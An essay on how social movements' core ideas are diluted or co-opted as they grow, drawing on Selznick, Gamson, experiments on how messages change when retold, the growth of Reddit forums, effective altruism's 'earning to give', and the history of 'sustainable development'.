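# Co-optation and Dilution of Core Ideas in Growing Social Movements

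## What it means for a movement's idea to be diluted or co-opted

In the early 1970s, many American organic growers used "organic" to mean unprocessed food produced without synthetic chemicals on a small farm and sold close to home. Since 2002, federal rules have allowed multinationals to label a frozen dinner "organic" even if it contains approved synthetic additives and was shipped across the continent.

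A social movement is an organised but informal effort to win some change, mostly by people without regular access to power. As it grows, outsiders start using its vocabulary. Firms print the words on packets and ministries write them into strategies. Sometimes they also adopt the practice the movement wanted. When they do not, critics usually call this co-optation or dilution, often without distinguishing between the two.

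A movement's core idea is the claim or demand that gave it its purpose, in a form precise enough to say what it rules out. An outsider could check whether "No logging in this forest" has lost content, but "Protect nature" rules out almost nothing, so it has little content to lose. Dilution occurs when people go on using the words of a core idea but the words rule out less than before, whether or not anyone intended it. Co-optation occurs when a body more powerful than the movement adopts its words, people or organisations without making the change that the movement sought. Often the body adopts the idea only in statements, labels or policies and leaves practice as it was, which is called symbolic adoption. A familiar form of this is greenwashing, which means making misleading claims that a product, firm or policy is good for the environment.

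An idea can be diluted without any powerful body being involved. The American sociologist William Gamson saw this happen to his book *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which compared 53 protest groups. *Three Perspectives on Three Books* (Williams, Gamson and Tilly, 1981) examined how other scholars had used it. Fewer than 30 per cent of the groups had violent encounters. Those that fought did slightly better than average, and those that only suffered attacks all failed. Gamson had expressly refused to conclude that violence works, and had argued that it grew out of confidence more than desperation. Most of the scholars who cited him kept the finding and dropped the argument around it. He complained of "uncritical simplification", but nobody had taken over his book or stood to gain from distorting it.

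Compromise, honest revision and defeat differ from dilution and co-optation, though each leaves a movement with less than it asked for, or with something else. In a compromise, members accept part of their demand and acknowledge that it is only part. The Townsend Movement, which began in 1934, wanted $200 a month for every American aged sixty or over, funded by a sales tax. It never got that, but according to Fuller's teaching chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935. Townsend's followers could have settled for the Act's much smaller pensions without diluting their idea, as long as they did not call those pensions the Townsend Plan.

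In an honest revision, a movement's members change the idea themselves, explain why, and withdraw the old version. The March of Dimes campaigned against polio from the late 1930s. Once a vaccine existed, it had met that aim, so it turned to birth defects. In a plain defeat, opponents refuse the idea, which keeps all its content but makes no progress.

Success is the outcome hardest to distinguish from co-optation. *Four Stages of Social Movements* (Christiansen, 2024) lists co-optation as one of five ways in which movements decline, alongside success, organisational failure, repression and establishment in the mainstream. A movement becomes established in the mainstream when the wider society takes over its goals, leaving it less to do. Christiansen's example is American labour, which the authorities once repressed brutally and whose right to bargain collectively is now mostly guaranteed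 by federal law. Co-optation, for Christiansen, happens when leaders come to associate more with the authorities than with their own constituents, perhaps after accepting a job on the promise of changing things from within. Both outcomes put former outsiders in positions within institutions, but they differ in whether anything changed for the people who remained outside.

### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

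The word had a more neutral sense when the American sociologist Philip Selznick brought it into the study of organisations. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) he defined co-optation as "the process of absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy ..." of an organisation to avert threats to its stability or existence. He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress set up in 1933 to build dams, make fertiliser and develop a poor farming region. The Authority had reason to fear local resistance, so it handed much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges and their advisers, who had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mainly represented better-off farmers.

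This won the Authority local support, but by Selznick's account the newcomers also changed the agency that absorbed them. The agricultural staff came to defend the colleges' interests inside the agency, and the Authority gave up a policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership. Activists mean nearly the reverse when they say that somebody has co-opted them.

Selznick distinguished co-optation that gives outsiders a share of actual power from co-optation that gives them only the outward signs of power and some of the responsibility. Activists who complain of co-optation mostly mean the second kind. An appointment to a committee looks the same from outside in either case, so observers can tell the two apart only by what the committee's parent body does afterwards.

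### Gamson's four outcomes

Gamson devised a way to count cases of co-optation. He studied 53 "challenging groups" active in the United States between 1800 and 1945, and asked whether each group's antagonists came to accept it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests" (quoted in Giugni, 1994, *The outcomes of social movements*), and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages during the challenge and its aftermath. Together, the answers give four possible outcomes, and Gamson's groups were divided among them as follows.

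| | Won new advantages | Won no new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| **Not accepted** | Preemption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Co-optation here means that a group's opponents accept it but the people it represents gain nothing. Co-optation is unusual under this strict definition. It happened to five of 53 groups, about 9 per cent, while more than four times as many collapsed. Of the 25 groups that won acceptance, 20 also won something for the people they represented.

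The figure supports little more than that. The "full response" cell can also include groups that won some of what they wanted and gave up the rest. Neither of Gamson's measures records whether a group's idea kept its original meaning, so the table doesn't show how common dilution is. Critics whom Giugni reviews also objected to the large share of trade unions in the sample, and pointed out that one group's success may have depended on another's. Gamson himself hardly used the four-way division in his analysis, which mostly treats acceptance and advantages separately. He also admitted, in a line that Williams and colleagues reprint, that he had "ripped each from its historical context".

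*Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998) summarises Steedly and Foley's 1979 reanalysis of Gamson's data, which found that success was most closely associated with goals that did not involve displacing the opponent. Specific and limited goals also helped. If that is right, leaders of a growing movement have a legitimate reason to ask for less, and some of what looks like dilution to outsiders will be strategy. But it may not be right, because Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data in 1980 and found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on its success. He argued that broad national crises mattered instead.

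### A before-and-after test

Gamson's categories classify groups, so to classify ideas we will ask what an idea ruled out before the movement grew, what it rules out now, and whether practice changed.

Evidence of a movement's early idea should come from a document of the time, such as a founding leaflet or a first standard, because veterans tend to remember the past as tidier than it was. For the idea's present content, binding wording in a contract or rule is better evidence than a slogan. Texts can't settle whether practice changed, so someone has to observe it directly.

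In a hypothetical case, parents in one town campaign for "fresh-cooked" school lunches, which they define in their leaflet as food cooked that morning, in the school's own kitchen, from raw ingredients. This rules out factory-cooked meals that a school reheats. Five years later, the campaign has spread to forty schools and a large catering firm sponsors it. The firm's contract defines "fresh-cooked" as "heated on the premises on the day of serving". Reheated factory meals now qualify, and the term excludes little except cold food and meals delivered hot. Of the forty schools, seven now cook from raw ingredients, up from six before the campaign.

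The parents' idea has been diluted, because the same words now rule out much less. The firm's use of those words is symbolic adoption, or very close to it. It is also co-optation, because the firm is the stronger party and took the words without making the change.

Suppose instead that thirty of the forty schools now cook from raw ingredients under the same weak contract. The idea is still diluted, because nothing in the wording would stop those schools from going back to factory meals next year. But most of the children are eating what the parents wanted them to eat, and a critic who had read only the contract would have called the campaign a failure. The questions about content and the question about practice can have different answers, so it is better to report both than to combine them into a single verdict.

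The test deliberately excludes the question of who caused a change in practice. Giugni calls causal attribution the principal difficulty in studying what movements achieve, and illustrates it with a case in which the cause seems obvious. In 1995 Shell announced plans to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea. Greenpeace called for a boycott, drivers avoided Shell's petrol stations, especially in Germany, and within weeks the company dropped the plan. Even here, he argues, one cannot rule out in advance that a third party, such as a politician, brought about the retreat. One can often tell whether an idea kept its content, and whether people act on it, without knowing who caused the change.

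### Whose original?

The term "co-opted" is open to objection because it seems to assume that a genuine version of the idea once existed and that the speaker knows which one it was. Activists who stayed outside institutions can then use the word to accuse those who engaged with them of being untrue to the cause. Guevara Fino (2025), in *The inner struggle*, reports that some scholars reject talk of authenticity for this reason. They argue that it means judging activists by categories that have little to do with how those activists experience politics, and they prefer to keep morality out of the analysis.

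Guevara Fino disagrees with them. He argues that activists themselves experience co-optation in moral terms and hold one another responsible for it, so an analysis that leaves out morality is incomplete. He instead proposes "moral authenticity", the importance that people attach to acting like the kind of person they aspire to be. Authenticity then describes the activist rather than the doctrine. A campaigner who joins a ministry may be living up to such an ideal or betraying it, and we cannot tell which from the movement's founding text.

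The before-and-after test answers part of the objection because it compares what the wording excluded at two dates, without judging anyone's sincerity. The parent who negotiated the catering contract may have been naive, worn out or right that nothing better was on offer, but the contract still allows reheated food. The test also does not assume that the older version was better. Some early demands were mistaken, and a movement improves by dropping them.

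Movements seldom have a single original idea against which to test for dilution. Fuller describes a rape crisis centre whose staff and volunteers split into two subcultures. One saw the centre's purpose as helping victims, and the other wanted to change the patriarchal structure of society. A well-run counselling service fulfils the first aim but is a retreat from the second. Anyone who applies the test therefore has to say whose statement is the baseline and from what year, and accept that another baseline might give a different answer. So a weaker form of the objection still holds. A finding of dilution is always relative to a named version of the idea, and it does not establish who the movement's real members were.

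### Why failures cannot give a rate

Most writing about dilution covers ideas that went wrong, because those cases are more interesting. Nobody writes an exposé about a slogan that kept its meaning, such as "votes for women." This selection makes any estimate of how often dilution happens very unreliable. Suppose that a hundred movements grow and ten of their ideas lose most of their content. If an author writes a book about those ten, every idea in it will have decayed. The same would be true of a book about ten diluted ideas if ninety of the hundred had decayed.

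A collection of diluted or co-opted ideas can't establish what causes these outcomes, just as it can't establish how often they occur. For example, if eight of ten diluted ideas had corporate sponsors, that is not evidence that sponsorship causes dilution if eight in ten of the ideas that survived intact had them too. Failures are useful because they can show that a mechanism exists and how it works step by step. Learning whether the mechanism makes a difference also requires cases where it was present and the idea survived. If those cases were chosen because the idea survived, they still don't show how often ideas survive.

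Gamson tried to deal with the problem by assembling what he called a "representative collection" of groups, most of them obscure and many of them failures, instead of writing about the famous ones. Critics found faults in his sample, but his figure of five in 53 is meaningful as a frequency because he chose the groups this way. A similar study of ideas would have to start from a list of movements drawn up before anyone looked at how their ideas fared.

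The last case to judge is that of AI risk ideas, whose outcome is still unknown. These ideas are that advanced AI could escape human control, that this could be catastrophic or fatal for humanity, and that AI development should be constrained accordingly.

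## How ideas change through retelling and fast recruitment

A movement's idea can change even without an opponent or a sponsor. Supporters may repeat the idea without the argument behind it, as Gamson's readers did with his finding about violence. The idea can also change when a movement recruits so quickly that most of its members have only just heard of the idea.

### A simple model of retelling

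If an idea comes with several conditions, and each person who passes it on keeps a fraction *f* of the conditions they heard, then *f*ⁿ of the original conditions remain after *n* retellings. If each person keeps nine-tenths, about 35 per cent survive ten retellings (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), even though nobody was especially careless. If each keeps eight-tenths, about 11 per cent survive.

Here *n* is the number of links in a chain of retelling, and an idea can reach a large public in few links. If everyone who hears it tells five people who haven't, it reaches more than two million people in nine rounds. But four-fifths of them hear it in the last round, so most of the public gets the version with the fewest conditions.

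Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, derive a similar decay for a single claim that is either true or false. If each retelling reverses the message with probability μ, the probability that it is still correct after *t* retellings is (1 + (1 − 2μ)ᵗ)/2. With a 5 per cent error rate, this probability falls to 67 per cent after ten retellings, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

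A listener could make up for this by consulting many independent chains, provided she knew exactly how often people err in each direction. Jackson and colleagues prove that even slight uncertainty about those rates limits what she can learn from any number of chains, and that this limit approaches zero as the chains get longer. If most of her friends say that avocados are good for cholesterol, she can't tell whether that's true or people tend to exaggerate the benefits. Likewise, a newcomer who hears the same short version of an idea from twenty supporters can't conclude that the founders put it that way.

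The *f*ⁿ model is too simple. It assumes the same loss at every link, but the first link may matter most. In *The impact of insufficient sleep on the serial reproduction of information*, Dickinson and Drummond (2025) had 155 young adults, some of them short of sleep, pass on stories in chains of up to three retellings. Stories decayed faster when retellers were tired, and most of the extra loss came from a tired person at the first retelling. The model also assumes that each person learns from a single source. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, describes a comparison in which people who learned once from each of two demonstrators did better than people who learned twice from the same one. The model also leaves out people who go back to the founding text, which returns them to *n* = 1.

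### Which parts disappear first

The model's most serious fault is that it treats all content as equally likely to disappear. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) ran online experiments with more than 5,000 people. Some listened to a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on, and were paid according to how faithfully they did so. Others heard either the original or a retelling and reported what they now believed. One retelling removed 34 per cent of the information about what the forecast predicted and 91 per cent of the information about how reliable it was. If a second retelling removed the same proportions of what was left, 44 per cent of the information about the prediction would remain, and less than 1 per cent of the information about its reliability.

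Information about the forecast's reliability was lost because it didn't come to mind while the speakers were talking. They remembered it when asked, and rated it as equally important to pass on. Given the choice, most preferred to have their bonus depend on conveying reliability, because they expected that to be easier. When Graeber and colleagues put a reminder on the recording screen, the difference between the two kinds of loss disappeared.

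Retelling made shaky forecasts sound firmer and well-supported ones sound weaker, so the two ended up having much the same influence. The paper's introduction gives a real-world example, the "4% rule", a standard piece of American advice on retirement savings. The rule began as a descriptive finding in a 1994 paper whose author warned that his data were unrepresentative and dangerous to extrapolate from. He later said he was surprised at how quickly people dropped the warnings.

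Details may also stop disappearing after enough retellings. In *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), a language model, rather than a chain of people, rewrote a short news article about library renovations 100 times in succession. On average, about nine of the article's 26 details survived, and nearly all the losses came in the first 20 rewrites. If details had kept disappearing at the same percentage rate, about a tenth of one detail would have remained at the end. The name of the city survived in every run, while hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one rewrite. People may not behave like this model, but if they do, a movement's idea has a core that can survive almost any amount of retelling. This helps only if the core includes the demanding part of the idea, and it apparently doesn't include qualifications.

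### How alarm grows while detail disappears

It would be natural to expect retelling to make ideas milder. The experiments on human chains suggest that it can do the reverse.

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, a widely used antibacterial agent whose safety was disputed, and then discussed it with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person talked to the third, and so on. The researchers divided everything that came up into 61 units of information and followed each one down the chains.

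In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 units. Thirteen reached the next link, and three reached the end in distorted form. People along the chain added seven new units, two of which also reached the end. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest over the first two links and then steadied at about 20 per cent per link, or *f* = 0.8. The chains' messages also became less alike. At the first position, an average of 53 per cent of the units in one chain's message were missing from another's, and by the tenth this had risen to 87 per cent. One group had come to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding.

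Moussaïd and colleagues found that all types of information disappeared at similar rates, which seems to contradict the result on economic forecasts. But the types they compared were mostly topics, such as side effects, personal anecdotes and the places where triclosan is found. They didn't compare claims with the caveats attached to them.

They also classed each sentence as alarming, reassuring or neutral. Both alarming and reassuring sentences were lost, but the reassuring ones disappeared faster. On their fitted curves, about 24 per cent of the alarming sentences and 11 per cent of the reassuring ones remained by the tenth person. At those rates, a message that began with equal numbers of each would end with far fewer alarming sentences, but they would outnumber the reassuring ones by more than two to one.

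The direction of this drift depended on who was talking. People who thought triclosan was dangerous tended to leave out the reassuring statements, and people who were less worried tended to do the opposite. In computer simulations based on these results, a neutral message became alarming when it passed through a group of worried people and reassuring when it passed through an unworried group. The participants began the experiment fairly worried about chemicals, which probably explains why the messages generally became more alarming.

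In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) asked whether the effect is stronger for dangers that people dread, meaning those that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and catastrophic. They recruited 154 people for 14 chains, each eight links long, in which participants wrote messages instead of talking. Half the chains dealt with nuclear energy and half with food additives, which the participants dreaded less. The first person in each chain read four articles that contained equal numbers of positive and negative statements. In the nuclear chains, 74 per cent of the statements passed on were negative, compared with 65 per cent in the additive chains. Negativity clearly rose along the nuclear chains, but the researchers could not distinguish any rise along the additive chains from chance.

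At the sixth link, each chain split in two. One person received only the fifth person's message, and another received both the message and the original articles. People who saw the originals distorted 20 per cent of statements, compared with 61 per cent for those who didn't, and they added more new material. Yet their messages about nuclear energy were much more negative than the first person's, and not measurably less negative than the other group's. That comparison used only seven messages from each group, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

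Hills said in a University of Warwick announcement (2018) that the more people share information, "the more resilient it becomes to correction". His results support this for tone but not for facts, since the original articles removed about two-thirds of the distortion. A movement that keeps circulating its founding text can therefore expect newcomers to get more details right, but it may not be able to undo a change in how frightening the idea sounds.

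Retelling does not always increase alarm. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that their language model muted emotion when it rewrote texts, especially morally charged negative emotion, and pulled both hedged and very assertive texts towards moderate confidence. The experiments on people used topics that already made most participants uneasy, but they still show that a message can lose content without losing intensity. A warning may reach the public with more alarm than its authors intended and without the conditions under which it applied.

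### Fast recruitment

Recruitment can change an idea even if every member repeats it perfectly, because newcomers may bring a different version. If a movement grows by a fraction *g* in a year and nobody leaves, newcomers make up *g*/(1 + *g*) of its members at the end of the year. That is 17 per cent if the movement grows by 20 per cent, and 50 per cent if it doubles. If a fraction *d* of the existing members leave but the movement still grows by *g*, the newcomers' share rises to (*g* + *d*)/(1 + *g*). A movement that grows by 20 per cent while losing 15 per cent of its existing members is therefore 29 per cent new.

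Fast recruitment changes a movement's idea only if newcomers understand it differently, don't soon learn the established version, and have enough influence to spread their own version. Mesoudi (2018), in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, explains that even a little migration eventually makes two populations genetically alike, but migrants can adopt the habits of the place they move to. In his models, a group can keep its distinctive culture despite steady immigration if newcomers are sufficiently inclined to copy the majority.

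A small extension of the formula shows why speed should matter. Suppose that all newcomers arrive with a simplified version of the idea, and that each year a fraction *a* of the members who hold it learn the full version. If the movement grows at a steady annual rate *g* and nobody leaves, the share of members with the simplified version settles at *g*/(*g* + *a*). If half of them learn the full version each year, that share is 29 per cent at 20 per cent growth and 67 per cent when the movement doubles annually. The share doesn't depend on the movement's size. Faster growth probably also reduces *a*, since a movement growing by 20 per cent has five established members to teach each newcomer, while one that doubles has only one.

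Good evidence on how fast recruitment changes ideas is scarce, and most of it comes from online forums, where researchers can count arrivals. The clearest case involving a political idea is r/antiwork, a Reddit forum. Vice described the anti-work position as going beyond working less to asking whether people could stop working altogether. According to Rutgers University, the forum grew from 180,000 members in October 2020 to more than 1.6 million. If nobody left, almost nine in ten of those members had joined since that October.

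Much of this growth was sudden. Medlar, Liu and Głowacka (2022), in *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore*, report that the forum gained more than 330,000 members, a 57 per cent increase, in two weeks after press coverage in October 2021. By the formula above, more than a third of the members were then new. Long-standing members complained that discussion of how a society could function without unnecessary labour had given way to screenshots, some of them fake, of people quitting their jobs. But when Medlar and colleagues used software to sort more than 11 million comments by topic, they found no major shift after the surge.

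This is weaker evidence that the idea survived than it first appears. The software detects what people talk about, but people discussing quitting can blame either one bad employer or employment itself. The "before" period also ran until mid-October 2021, when the forum had already grown from 80,000 members to more than half a million, so the baseline would include any earlier change. *Measuring the rise and fall of a subreddit using text analytics* (2023) likewise found stable figures for r/antiwork and concluded that they were misleading, given what members perceived.

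The same data show that the number of participants is a poor measure of influence. More than 42 per cent of the people who commented on r/antiwork did so only once, while the most active 1 per cent wrote almost 30 per cent of the comments. The moderators also tended to hold more radical views than the newer members, many of whom wanted to reform work rather than abolish it.

Other forums have absorbed surges without much damage. NoSleep, where people post original horror stories, had about 240,000 subscribers in May 2014, when Reddit began subscribing every new user to it automatically. Kiene and colleagues interviewed members, writers and moderators for *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2016) and concluded that the forum kept its norms because it already had systems for enforcing them. But a rule about how to comment on a horror story is easier to enforce than a shared understanding of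 a political demand. People who join as a group may also be harder to absorb than people who join one at a time. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026) cites research on mergers between guilds in the game World of Warcraft, where the outcome depended partly on the relationships and practices newcomers already shared.

Some evidence suggests that the effect of a surge depends on its size relative to the existing community. Medlar and colleagues cite a study in which sudden spikes disrupted small communities more than large ones. That fits the formula, but none of these studies separates the effect of speed from that of size by comparing communities that reached the same size at different speeds. For now, the case for slow growth is based more on the formula than on observed communities.

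### Earning to give

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how people can do the most good with their time and money. One of its early ideas was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, defended it in a fifteen-page journal article, and another early member wrote a hundred-page thesis on it.

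The argument needed that much space because it has conditions. If you turn down a job in banking, whoever takes it will probably give away less than you would have. But you may still do more good by working on a problem directly. It also matters what skills the job would teach you and whether your cause is short of money or people, so earning to give is good advice for some people and bad advice for others.

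MacAskill and others then explained the idea to journalists in a simpler form. They expected some distortion but thought it was worth accepting to reach far more readers than a philosophy journal could. One resulting headline was "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Soon effective altruists were hearing their movement described as a plan to earn as much as possible and donate it to the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

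Here, most of the conditions disappeared in only one or two retellings, when the movement's own spokesmen simplified the argument and newspapers shortened it again. By the before-and-after test, the headline rules out less than the article did, because it omits the article's advice that some people would do better in another career. But it is also more extreme, because it turns advice for some people into a rule for everyone.

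In 2017, Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, used this case to argue that people building the movement should prefer high-fidelity channels, which preserve an idea's conditions and qualifications, and be cautious about others. Vaughan accepted that simplified press coverage is sometimes fine because it reaches many more people. Vaughan judged a channel by how many ideas it can carry, how deeply it can treat them, how much feedback the audience can give, and whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds. A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four counts, while a long private conversation does well. This reasoning made the Centre sceptical of the mass media.

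Vaughan also raised the possibility of dilution. At the time, when effective altruists called a cause "high impact", they meant that there was strong evidence or argument for it and that the problem was large, neglected and solvable. Vaughan imagined the phrase coming to mean only that a cause had some evidence behind it and some plausible ways to work on it. Supporting effective altruism would then commit a person to very little. Vaughan was unsure whether this was a serious worry, and claimed only that low-fidelity channels would make it significantly worse if it was.

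The headlines are good evidence that retelling removed the conditions from earning to give, but showing that the movement itself adopted the short version would require knowing what members believed before and after the publicity.

Leaders also have a reason to simplify deliberately. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled people as differing in how much they know about a movement and how favourably they view it. He supposed that favourability follows a bell curve in a population of about a billion. A movement that attracts only people at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average would then have 72,000 members, and lowering the threshold to 3.7 would raise that to about 107,000. Dropping an unpopular idea could easily make that much difference. Cotton-Barratt called this a potentially powerful tool but urged great care, since the larger movement might be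 promoting something much less valuable.

### Whether movements soften or become more extreme

Some effective altruists thought Vaughan was worried about the wrong risk. They argued that highly idealistic and intellectual movements are more likely to become extreme and sect-like than bland, because a position that outsiders reject can win its holder credit among insiders. They pointed to European socialism in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Communists became more extreme and either failed to win influence or, in the Soviet Union and China, took power and became corrupt. Social democrats, whom critics often accused of diluting socialism, helped build successful welfare states.

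Socialism is a strange example here because one wing of it softened while the other hardened. It shows that the same idea can soften or harden, but one movement isn't enough to establish which is more common. The supporter of this view who offered the example conceded that the question was very hard and wanted historians from outside the movement to study it.

The triclosan simulations suggest how both could happen at once. If messages drift towards what the people repeating them already believe, an idea should become more extreme as it circulates among committed members and more ordinary as it circulates among people with ordinary views. This is an extrapolation from small experiments about a chemical, and nobody has tested it on movements. But if it holds, a movement that recruits slowly and selectively to avoid dilution also makes it easier for its members to radicalise one another.

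Restricting transmission also has more immediate drawbacks. One critic of the Centre's caution, who had trained hundreds of activists to use social media, agreed that books and long conversations convey ideas better. But people on social media still discuss a movement that stays off it, and they rely on second-hand accounts, often from people who half understand the idea or are using it for an argument of their own. The critic proposed that the movement post its own version, much as some groups that warn about AI risk now fund online content creators. The forked chains of Jagiello and Hills give this some support, since access to the original articles corrected many factual errors even after five retellings.

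A cautious movement also misses out on recruits. Cotton-Barratt describes a movement with 10,000 members that gains ten a day and will eventually reach 100,000. Ten extra recruits bring all its later growth forward by a day, which makes each of them worth about 25 years of one member's work. If the movement will only ever reach 20,000, the figure is two and a half years. But publicity can also drive away more people than it attracts. In another example, a controversial publicity opportunity attracts 300 people but permanently puts off 1 per cent of an eventual million, or 10,000 people. In a foreword added in 2017, he noted that large movements are harder to coordinate and that the best size for some ideas may be quite small.

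All these figures depend on the movement's eventual size, which its leaders can only guess when deciding how fast to grow. They also hold only if later members work for the same idea as earlier ones.

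## How a definition becomes vaguer as more groups adopt it: sustainable development

The idea of sustainable development spread mainly through governments, UN agencies, development banks and business associations. They adopted it in negotiated texts, which any of them could refuse to sign. Negotiators changed the definition on purpose, often to win over someone who objected to it. They had the earlier wording in front of them, so careless retelling explains little of the change.

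### From limits on growth to more growth

The term "sustainable" was first used in forestry. In the early eighteenth century, when Europe was running short of wood, the German Hans Carl von Carlowitz used it to argue for managing forests over the long term. It acquired its modern environmental meaning in 1972, when *The Limits to Growth*, a report to an international group called the Club of Rome, argued for a "sustainable" world system. The same year, *A Blueprint for Survival*, by the editors of the British magazine *The Ecologist*, stated that "indefinite growth of whatever type can not be sustained by finite resources" (quoted in Paton, *What's Left of Sustainable Development?*). Economists such as Herman Daly concluded that a sustainable society needed a steady-state economy, with a low throughput of energy and materials. Sustainability in this sense was incompatible with the economic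 policy of practically every government in the world.

Some allies wanted gentler language from the start. *Three pillars of sustainability* (Purvis, Mao and Robinson, 2018) reports that a World Council of Churches commission found in 1974 that "sustainable society" was more palatable than talk of limits. Governments of developing countries had a more serious objection to limits. At the UN's first environmental conference, in Stockholm in 1972, they suspected that rich countries' concern about pollution would restrict everyone else's development. They rejected low growth as well as no growth.

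The new UN Environment Programme, under the Canadian Maurice Strong, looked for a middle position. Strong promoted "eco-development", which he said should mean "better growth, sounder growth and perhaps even more growth in qualitative terms". Officials also began to count poverty among the causes of environmental damage, which made development part of the solution. Under this definition, poor countries could grow, and so could rich ones if their growth was of the right kind. Some still found this too radical. Ignacy Sachs, an economist who advised the programme, later claimed that the American administration had vetoed the term "eco-development" in international forums.

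"Sustainable development" came into wider use in 1980, when two conservation organisations and the UN Environment Programme used it in their World Conservation Strategy. They still wanted a new international economic order and expected development to stay within ecological limits. But development was now the aim, and those limits were a condition on it.

In 1987 a UN commission chaired by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland produced the definition most people now quote. Sustainable development meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". The definition doesn't mention the environment. Elsewhere in the report, the commission accepted that there were limits, but not absolute ones, because better technology and social organisation could "make way for a new era of economic growth". The commission's secretary-general had been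 environment director at the OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation, which was already promoting markets as a tool of environmental policy. In 1988 the World Bank endorsed the new definition, which no longer ruled out growth anywhere, and the G7 governments followed in 1989.

By the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, the coalition included 178 governments, more than a thousand campaigning and civil society groups, and big companies. The companies took part through a Business Council for Sustainable Development, which Strong had invited them to form and which helped pay for the conference. Governments signed Agenda 21, an action plan that recommended freer trade and more growth in both rich and poor countries. Paton points out that Brundtland's commission had tried to make growth consistent with its environmental and social goals, whereas Agenda 21 made growth the means of achieving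 them. A finance ministry could now present its ordinary trade policy as environmental policy. The plan contained no binding agreements on implementation. At the follow-up summit in Johannesburg in 2002, governments accepted almost 300 voluntary partnerships with companies and charities as an official way to carry it out.

In 2015 all 193 UN member states adopted the Sustainable Development Goals, a set of 17 goals with 169 targets, most of them due by 2030. One goal calls for economic growth, and others cover the climate, the oceans and life on land. The goals are not legally binding, so a government can pursue the ones it likes and ignore the rest. But they also partly reversed the trend towards vagueness, because many of the targets contain numbers and dates, which make it clear when a country has missed them.

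Compared with the *Blueprint*, this is a drastic loss of content, because economic growth, which the word ruled out in 1972, is now one of the Goals. But Paton notes that when UN officials wrote about sustainability, they never meant the no-growth version. On that reading, they attached the ecologists' word to a different idea rather than weakening the original. The older idea was not obviously better either, because a worldwide halt to growth in 1972, without enormous redistribution, would have left most people in developing countries poor.

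### The three pillars

By 2001 academics were calling it a "common view" that sustainability has economic, social and environmental pillars. The usual diagram shows three overlapping circles with sustainability in the middle. Purvis and colleagues searched the literature for the source of this scheme and found no original text that set it out or justified it.

The earliest version of the circles they found was in a 1987 paper by the economist Edward Barbier. He had developing countries in mind, and his economic goals were to reduce poverty, increase equity and supply more useful goods and services. He said that the goals of the three systems would conflict and require trade-offs. In the 1990s, UN bodies made "economic growth" the economic component and described the three components as "mutually reinforcing", without discussing what to do when they conflicted.

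Purvis and colleagues think that the pillars emerged from several schools of thought, including conservation, development studies and ecological economics, which had little in common except dissatisfaction with the existing economy. If so, the economic pillar began as the object of their shared criticism and became a goal that everyone was supposed to support once it stood for growth and ranked equally with the other two.

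Because the three pillars rank equally, a government that drains a marsh to build a port can say that it has balanced them and that the jobs outweighed the harm to birds. Some scholars prefer to draw the economy as a circle inside society, and society as a circle inside the natural world, because that makes it harder to treat economic gains as compensation for ecological losses. Robert Goodland and Daly wanted the three kinds of sustainability kept separate, and complained in 1996 that the term was turning into a "landfill dump for everyone's environmental and social wishlists".

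### What vague wording buys

Suppose three governments are negotiating a forest agreement. They plan to clear 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 hectares a year, and each will sign only a text that permits its own plan. A limit of 10,000 hectares would get one signature, while a limit of 60,000 would get all three but require nobody to change anything. If a fourth government joins and plans to clear 90,000 hectares, the limit must rise to 90,000 to get its signature. An agreement negotiated on these terms must permit the most destructive plan of any government that signs it.

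A promise to "use forests sustainably" has the same effect without including an embarrassing number. Each government can interpret the phrase as setting a different limit. If the government that clears the least forest complains about the one that clears the most, the latter can reply that its clearing is sustainable, and nothing in the text contradicts it. The vague wording made it possible for governments to agree, but it also prevents them from holding each other to the agreement.

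Governments sometimes sign texts that oblige them to change, because others promise to do the same or offer them money, or because refusing would look bad at home. A vague agreement can also become stricter later. At Rio, governments signed a climate convention that aimed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but didn't say how much warming would be dangerous. The parties later interpreted the aim as keeping warming below 2°C or 1.5°C.

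The political scientist James Meadowcroft sees the ambiguity as an advantage, since it let sustainable development act as a "bridging" concept between people with very different interests. Scoones (2007) makes a similar case in *Sustainability*, calling the word a "boundary term" that lets scientists and politicians work together without first agreeing on what it means. In the years around Rio, it brought together governments, campaigners, academics and companies on a scale that he thinks may be unparalleled. They set up conventions on climate change, biodiversity and desertification, and research groups gained access to policymakers that they could not have expected a few years earlier.

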